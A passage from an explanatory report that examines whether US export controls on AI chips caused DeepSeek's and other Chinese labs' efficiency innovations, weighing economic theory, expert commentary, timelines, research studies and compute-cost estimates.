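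According to CNAS, nobody has measured the effect directly because researchers would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the American models' outputs, and they have neither the base model nor the data. A full-size test would also cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Benchmark patterns don't settle the question, because Chinese models' relative strength in science and coding is consistent with both distillation and a decision to concentrate on commercially useful skills. The labs themselves could run the comparison cheaply on small models, but publishing the result would mean admitting that they had the data.

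## Whether export controls caused the efficiency gains

Training on answers from American models may have improved Chinese ones, but it cannot have produced latent attention or sparse attention, which many commentators credit to the US export controls. Their argument draws on an old idea in economics that a shortage of something leads people to invent ways of using less of it.

### The direction and the rate of invention

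The economist John Hicks proposed in 1932 that when one input, such as labour, becomes more expensive relative to the others, businesses look for inventions that save it, which economists call induced innovation. W. E. G. Salter objected in 1960 that a firm benefits from any cut in its costs, whichever input the saving comes from, so an input's high price alone gives the firm no reason to prefer inventions that save that input.

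Daron Acemoglu of MIT set out a fuller theory, directed technical change, in 2002. In his model, scarcity has two opposing effects. It raises the price of the input, which makes each unit saved more valuable, but it also leaves fewer units to which an invention can apply. A method that cuts computing costs by 10 per cent saves $50 million a year for a lab that spends $500 million on compute, and $700 million for one that spends $7 billion, roughly OpenAI's estimated level in 2024. The balance depends on the elasticity of substitution σ between compute C and the other inputs M:

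incentive to make compute more productive, relative to other inputs ∝ (C/M)^((σ − 1)/σ)

If a rule cuts a lab's compute tenfold, the relative incentive rises tenfold when σ is 0.5 and falls to about a third of its previous level when σ is 2. The effect changes direction at σ = 1. Whitfill and Wu's estimates for AI labs are about 2.6 and about zero, so the theory alone cannot determine whether a chip shortage raises or lowers the incentive.

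Britain's cotton shortage during the American Civil War is a close parallel. Using patent records, the economist W. Walker Hanlon showed in 2015 that when the war cut off most of Britain's supply of American cotton, British inventors turned to machines that could process lower-quality Indian cotton.

Hicks's idea is about which input invention saves, not how much progress researchers make in total. Acemoglu showed in 2010 that a shortage speeds up invention overall if new technology makes an extra unit of the scarce input less valuable, and slows it down if new technology makes that unit more valuable. A chip shortage could therefore lead a lab to focus on saving compute and still leave it with fewer discoveries.

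### The dispute over DeepSeek

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published two days after Nvidia's share price collapsed, makes the strongest claim for the controls' influence. It argued that "Scarcity fosters innovation" and called China's efficient training methods a "direct result" of the controls. It reasoned that labs with plenty of chips feel less pressure to use them well, while Chinese engineers knew they could not win by adding more hardware. The commentary offers no evidence of what DeepSeek would have done with more chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) still used DeepSeek as its example of a lab adapting to hardware limits instead of being held back by them.

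John Bansemer and Kyle Miller of CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, made the narrower claim that constraints "likely catalysed some of these innovations", giving memory management and the use of synthetic data as examples. Their claim concerns the direction of the constraints' effect and allows for other causes.

In RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim rejected the idea that the controls had backfired. They argued that American companies also look for efficiency within fixed budgets, as small models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku show, and that a shortage of compute limits the experiments that lead to new methods. They also said the controls had not had much time to work, since DeepSeek got its A100s before the rules and trained V3 on H800s. If less compute led to better innovation, they added, start-ups with few chips would lead the field rather than companies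 that had spent over $500 million on chips. That is a good objection to the claim that scarcity raises the rate of invention, but it does not address Bansemer and Miller's claim.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2025) estimated that the cost of reaching a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. He placed V3 about a year after the American models it resembled and about a factor of two behind them in quality. Together, the fourfold and twofold differences meant that a training run eight times cheaper would have been normal. Eight times V3's $5.6 million is about $45 million, and he put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars. He therefore called V3 "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve" and said the controls were "not the main factor" in DeepSeek's innovation.

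Amodei competes with DeepSeek and campaigns for the controls, and outsiders cannot check his figure for Sonnet. Lin and Heim estimate that the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, or falls about 2.8-fold a year, which is somewhat slower than Amodei's fourfold rate. At their rate, a run 5.7 times cheaper would have been normal. At either rate, the comparison shows that DeepSeek's progress was not unusually fast, but it cannot show why DeepSeek's engineers chose their methods or whether they would have matched the trend without the controls.

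In its April 2026 essay, Epoch AI accepted that scarcity can encourage risk-taking, because a failed gamble on an unusual design wastes far less compute at a lab with small training runs. But it judged that labs with more compute probably innovate faster overall, because they can test more ideas, pay more for researchers and gain more from methods whose benefits grow with scale. It pointed out that Google and OpenAI produced the modern language model, the scaling laws and the first reasoning models, but conceded that these inventions may not have needed much compute. The transformer's inventors, for example, trained all their models on eight chips.

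Liang Wenfeng's comments offer evidence for both sides. In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he said that money was never DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He also said DeepSeek studied new model structures to get stronger models from "limited resources", which fits induced innovation. But when asked what Chinese companies lacked for innovation, he named confidence and the skill of organising talented people. He also traced latent attention to a researcher's study of how attention designs had evolved.

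Liang Wenfeng's most direct statement comes from a meeting with investors in May 2026. A transcript leaked on 23 July, according to Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026). In the translation in The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026), Liang says that American labs don't develop the ability to control costs because they don't have to. Neither he nor DeepSeek has confirmed the transcript, and a founder raising money has reason to present a shortage as a source of strength.

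### Whether the work began after the controls

If the controls caused the efficiency work, it should have started or sped up after the first controls in October 2022. DeepSeek's record cannot show such a change because everything it has published came after that date. In DarkWaves' *The Madness of High-Flyer*, an interview from May 2023, Liang described DeepSeek as a newly created company. Its publications also came after ChatGPT, which gave Chinese investors and engineers a separate reason to build language models.

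Researchers were working to save compute before the export controls. In October 2021, a year before the controls, Alibaba researchers reported pre-training a mixture-of-experts model with 10 trillion parameters in ten days on only 512 GPUs. Google's multi-query attention and IBM's 8-bit training both date from 2019. The controls may still have made this work more urgent for Chinese labs.

October 2023, when a new rule ended legal sales of the H800, is a better date to test. DeepSeek published fine-grained experts three months later and latent attention seven months later. Liang said a team needed months to get latent attention working, so DeepSeek may have begun that work before or after the rule.

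### Whether the methods saved what the rules cut

Induced innovation predicts that DeepSeek would save the resource that the rules made scarce. For V3's H800s, that was interconnect bandwidth alone.

| Method | What it saves | Match with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained experts (January 2024) | Arithmetic | Poor: it adds traffic between chips, where the H800 was weak |
| GRPO (February 2024) | Memory and arithmetic | Poor: the H800 had lost neither |
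| Latent attention (May 2024) | Memory when serving users | Poor: the H800 had full memory, and the H20 had more |
| FP8 training (December 2024) | Arithmetic, memory and traffic | Partial |
| Avoiding tensor parallelism (December 2024) | Traffic inside a server | Strong: the rule had more than halved this bandwidth |
| DeepSeek Sparse Attention (September 2025) | Arithmetic and memory reading on long texts | Partial: the H20 had little computing speed but fast memory |
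| Cache sharing in V4.1-Flash (September 2026) | Memory when serving users | Good: the US had restricted high-bandwidth memory since December 2024 |

Working around slow links between chips is the innovation that best fits the export-control explanation, but it is also the least useful outside China, since a lab with H100s would gain little from it. Hanlon found the same pattern with cotton, where inventors adapted to the inferior material they could get. The methods that other labs copied, such as latent attention and sparse attention, reduce memory use or computation, which every lab wants to do.

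The choice of method helps show whether export controls caused the gains only where the rules weakened one part of the chip and left the others alone. A defender of the scarcity argument can reply that the rules also cut the total number of chips China could buy. But a general shortage encourages savings of any kind, so every row in the table would count as a match and the prediction could not fail.

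### Whether labs without the shortage made similar gains

The controls applied to every lab in China, but most did not respond as DeepSeek did. In 2024, an interviewer remarked to Liang that most Chinese companies copied the architecture of Meta's Llama models and built applications on top. Liang thought this was reasonable for a company that wanted products quickly. DeepSeek redesigned attention under the same shortage, so the shortage cannot fully explain its work.

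Labs outside China with modest budgets but unrestricted access to chips also saved compute. In December 2023, a month before DeepSeek's first paper on the technique, the French start-up Mistral released a mixture-of-experts model with about 47 billion parameters, of which it uses about 13 billion for each token. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came fairly close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. The team's program scored 80.3 on a standard competition measure, against AlphaFold 2's 90.2, with roughly half the training compute. These cases suggest that a small budget can encourage efficiency even without export controls.

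The most important comparison is with the large American labs, but it is also the hardest to make because they publish few of their efficiency improvements. Amodei says every leading company regularly finds improvements of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x and very occasionally 10x. If he is right, DeepSeek was unusual mainly in publishing its methods.

Liang's own estimates do not suggest that scarcity had put Chinese labs ahead in efficiency. In July 2024, nearly two years after the first controls, he guessed that the best Chinese models needed four times the compute of the best foreign ones, with a factor of two from weaker architecture and training and another factor of two from less efficient use of data.

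*DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* (Zhang, 2026) reports that minutes of the investor meeting put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies, with about a twentieth of their computing power. If effective compute at the frontier grows roughly 12-fold a year, a lab with a twentieth of the compute and equally good methods would be about 14 months behind, which is within the reported range. The growth rate is rough and the minutes are unconfirmed, but taken at face value, these figures suggest that by 2026 DeepSeek had caught up with its rivals in efficiency but had not overtaken them.

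### Whether tighter rules brought more gains

If scarcity drives efficiency, greater scarcity should bring larger efficiency gains. The controls were mild in their first year, when Nvidia could legally sell the A800 and H800 to China. Gregory Allen of CSIS told Congress that Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion between the end of October 2022 and the end of October 2023. The rules tightened in October 2023, December 2024 and April 2025, then loosened for the H20 in mid-2025 and the H200 in 2026.

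DeepSeek's output does not obviously follow that pattern. Its largest measured saving in training came from mixture of experts, which needed about 2.5 to 3.5 times less compute than its dense models. It published that design early in 2024, when its H800s were still fairly new. Engram, published in 2026 after several rounds of tighter export controls, brought a gain of only about 1.09 times. The gains probably shrank because researchers tend to find large and easy savings first. For serving, the later methods saved far more. V4.1-Flash, which has the smallest cache of any DeepSeek model for long texts, came out a month after Beijing let the first H200s into China, but DeepSeek must have designed it much earlier.

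Comparing Chinese labs doesn't clearly show whether export controls caused the efficiency gains either. Alibaba and ByteDance could train on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia, so they were probably less constrained than DeepSeek, but they still produced GSPO, DAPO and the original hyper-connections.

A proper test would also require knowing how short of chips DeepSeek was. According to the leaked minutes, it had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most delivered in the previous two months, which implies fewer than 10,000 before the spring of 2026. SemiAnalysis's count for January 2025 comes to about 24,500 H100 equivalents for training, though it includes chips shared with High-Flyer. Amodei relied on that count when he wrote that DeepSeek was not substantially more constrained than American companies. If the minutes are right, he underestimated the shortage, and scarcity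 may have influenced DeepSeek more than he thought.

### Studies of Chinese researchers and companies

Jin and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to measure a response to the controls. They counted how often developers copied, or forked, software projects on GitHub in the weeks around four American policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022 and the export rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. Among developers they classed as Chinese, forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week, or about one extra fork a week for every seven projects. Among those they classed as American, the increase was 0.012.

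The study infers a developer's country from the time of day, counting activity before 18:00 as Chinese and later activity as American. If the timestamps are in universal time, as GitHub's usually are, the Chinese group also includes Europe's working day and the American morning. The weeks after the December 2024 rule also include the release of DeepSeek-V3 on 26 December, which would have attracted developers even without the rule. Forks show interest in open software but are weak evidence that anyone found a way to save compute.

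Their second measure addresses the question more directly. They searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers for terms linked to saving compute, such as "quantization", "KV cache" and "GPU-hours", and tracked the difference between Chinese and American counts after the third quarter of 2022. The Chinese count grew faster, but the counts don't adjust for growth in each country's total research. Suppose both countries publish 100 such papers a quarter, and total AI research then grows by 50 per cent in China and 10 per cent in the United States. A gap of 40 papers opens even if the share of papers on saving compute stays the same in both countries. The sample also starts in 2022, so it covers only three quarters before the controls and can't show whether the trend began earlier.

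Studies of other US restrictions suggest that sanctions can reduce innovation. The Entity List names companies that American exporters cannot supply with controlled goods without a licence, and the number of Chinese firms on it grew from 3 in 2010 to 345 in 2022. Economists compared listed and unlisted firms before and after listing and found that the listed firms' patents fell in number and in quality, as measured by citations. However, listing is a harsher measure than a limit on chip speed, and the US government chooses firms for reasons that may also affect their research.

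Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) note in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* that there is still little empirical evidence on how the controls affect targeted companies' finances.

The effects of export controls are easier to test with an older US rule. In 2007 the government drew up a list of 77 product groups to restrict because of their possible military use in China, then dropped 18 of them. Economists can compare Chinese firms that depended on the restricted products with firms that depended on the dropped ones. They can't make the same comparison among AI labs, because the chip rules applied to all of China at once.

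### What the shortage cost

The best-documented delay was to R1's successor. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had planned to release the model that May, but had persistent problems training it on Huawei's Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia's for training. Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips, so both Chinese and US policy contributed to the delay.

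Chinese researchers mostly describe scarcity as a handicap. At a summit at Tsinghua University, Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, called computing scale the most significant disadvantage, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Speakers there put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American labs within three to five years below 20 per cent. Tang Jie of Zhipu said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening", according to Epoch AI. Such remarks can also be appeals for government support and investment, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that the controls helped.

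According to the leaked minutes, Liang blamed compute for all the differences in talent, models and applications. He reportedly said that the largest American models have about 800 billion active parameters, roughly ten times as many as China's best, and that DeepSeek could not afford to train one even if it spent all of its new funding on compute. That funding was about $7 billion. By the usual rule of thumb, training such a model on 45 trillion tokens, the number used for V4.1-Flash, would take 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP. At the speed of V3's training run, this is about 180 million GPU-hours. Finishing in three months would take some 83,000 chips, which would cost $2.5 billion at $30,000 each. Liang's statement is therefore plausible only if he was also counting experiments, buildings and the cost of serving the model.

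Elsewhere in the transcript, he says that Chinese labs lag in post-training mainly because they have less high-quality labelled data, and that neither money nor chips limits how fast they can catch up. He also says that early research on how models might keep learning after training needs ideas and very few chips. Chip scarcity seems to hurt most when a lab has to test a promising idea on large models, as MiniMax found with linear attention.

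### Why efficiency raises demand for compute

After R1's release, many investors assumed that efficient methods would reduce the need for chips. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, responded by citing the Jevons paradox, the observation that more efficient use of a resource can increase total consumption. Epoch AI warned in an early 2025 essay that this does not always happen. Better irrigation has often increased water use, while more efficient cars have mostly reduced spending on fuel. The effect depends on how strongly demand responds. If halving the compute for a task leads people to run 2.8 times as many tasks, total compute rises by 40 per cent, but if they run only 1.4 times as many, it falls by 30 per cent.

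The essay gives two reasons to expect a strong response in AI. A better method makes a large training run more worthwhile because the same compute produces a better model. Cheaper AI also takes over work that people or other software used to do. Spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while the compute needed for a given result fell about threefold a year. Spending on computers as a whole also rose as they became more efficient, until it reached roughly 1 per cent of US GDP in about 2000. Its share then fell as the market became saturated. The same could happen to AI if models stop improving.

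Amodei says that labs spend efficiency gains on better models. In his example, a method that doubles efficiency lets a lab build a $10 million model for $5 million, or a $100 million model for $50 million. James Sanders of CNAS says in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* that any given capability needs less compute over time, while the frontier needs more.

Acemoglu's 2010 result implies that a chip shortage discourages, overall, the invention of methods that make each additional chip more valuable, even if it makes a lab more careful with the chips it has. Epoch AI expected latent attention, shared experts and DeepSeek's load balancing to keep improving models at much larger scales, which puts them in this category and weakens the case that scarcity speeds up invention.

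DeepSeek has used its efficiency gains to scale up training, as Amodei predicted. V4-Pro's pre-training took about three times the compute of V3's, and the company now plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips.
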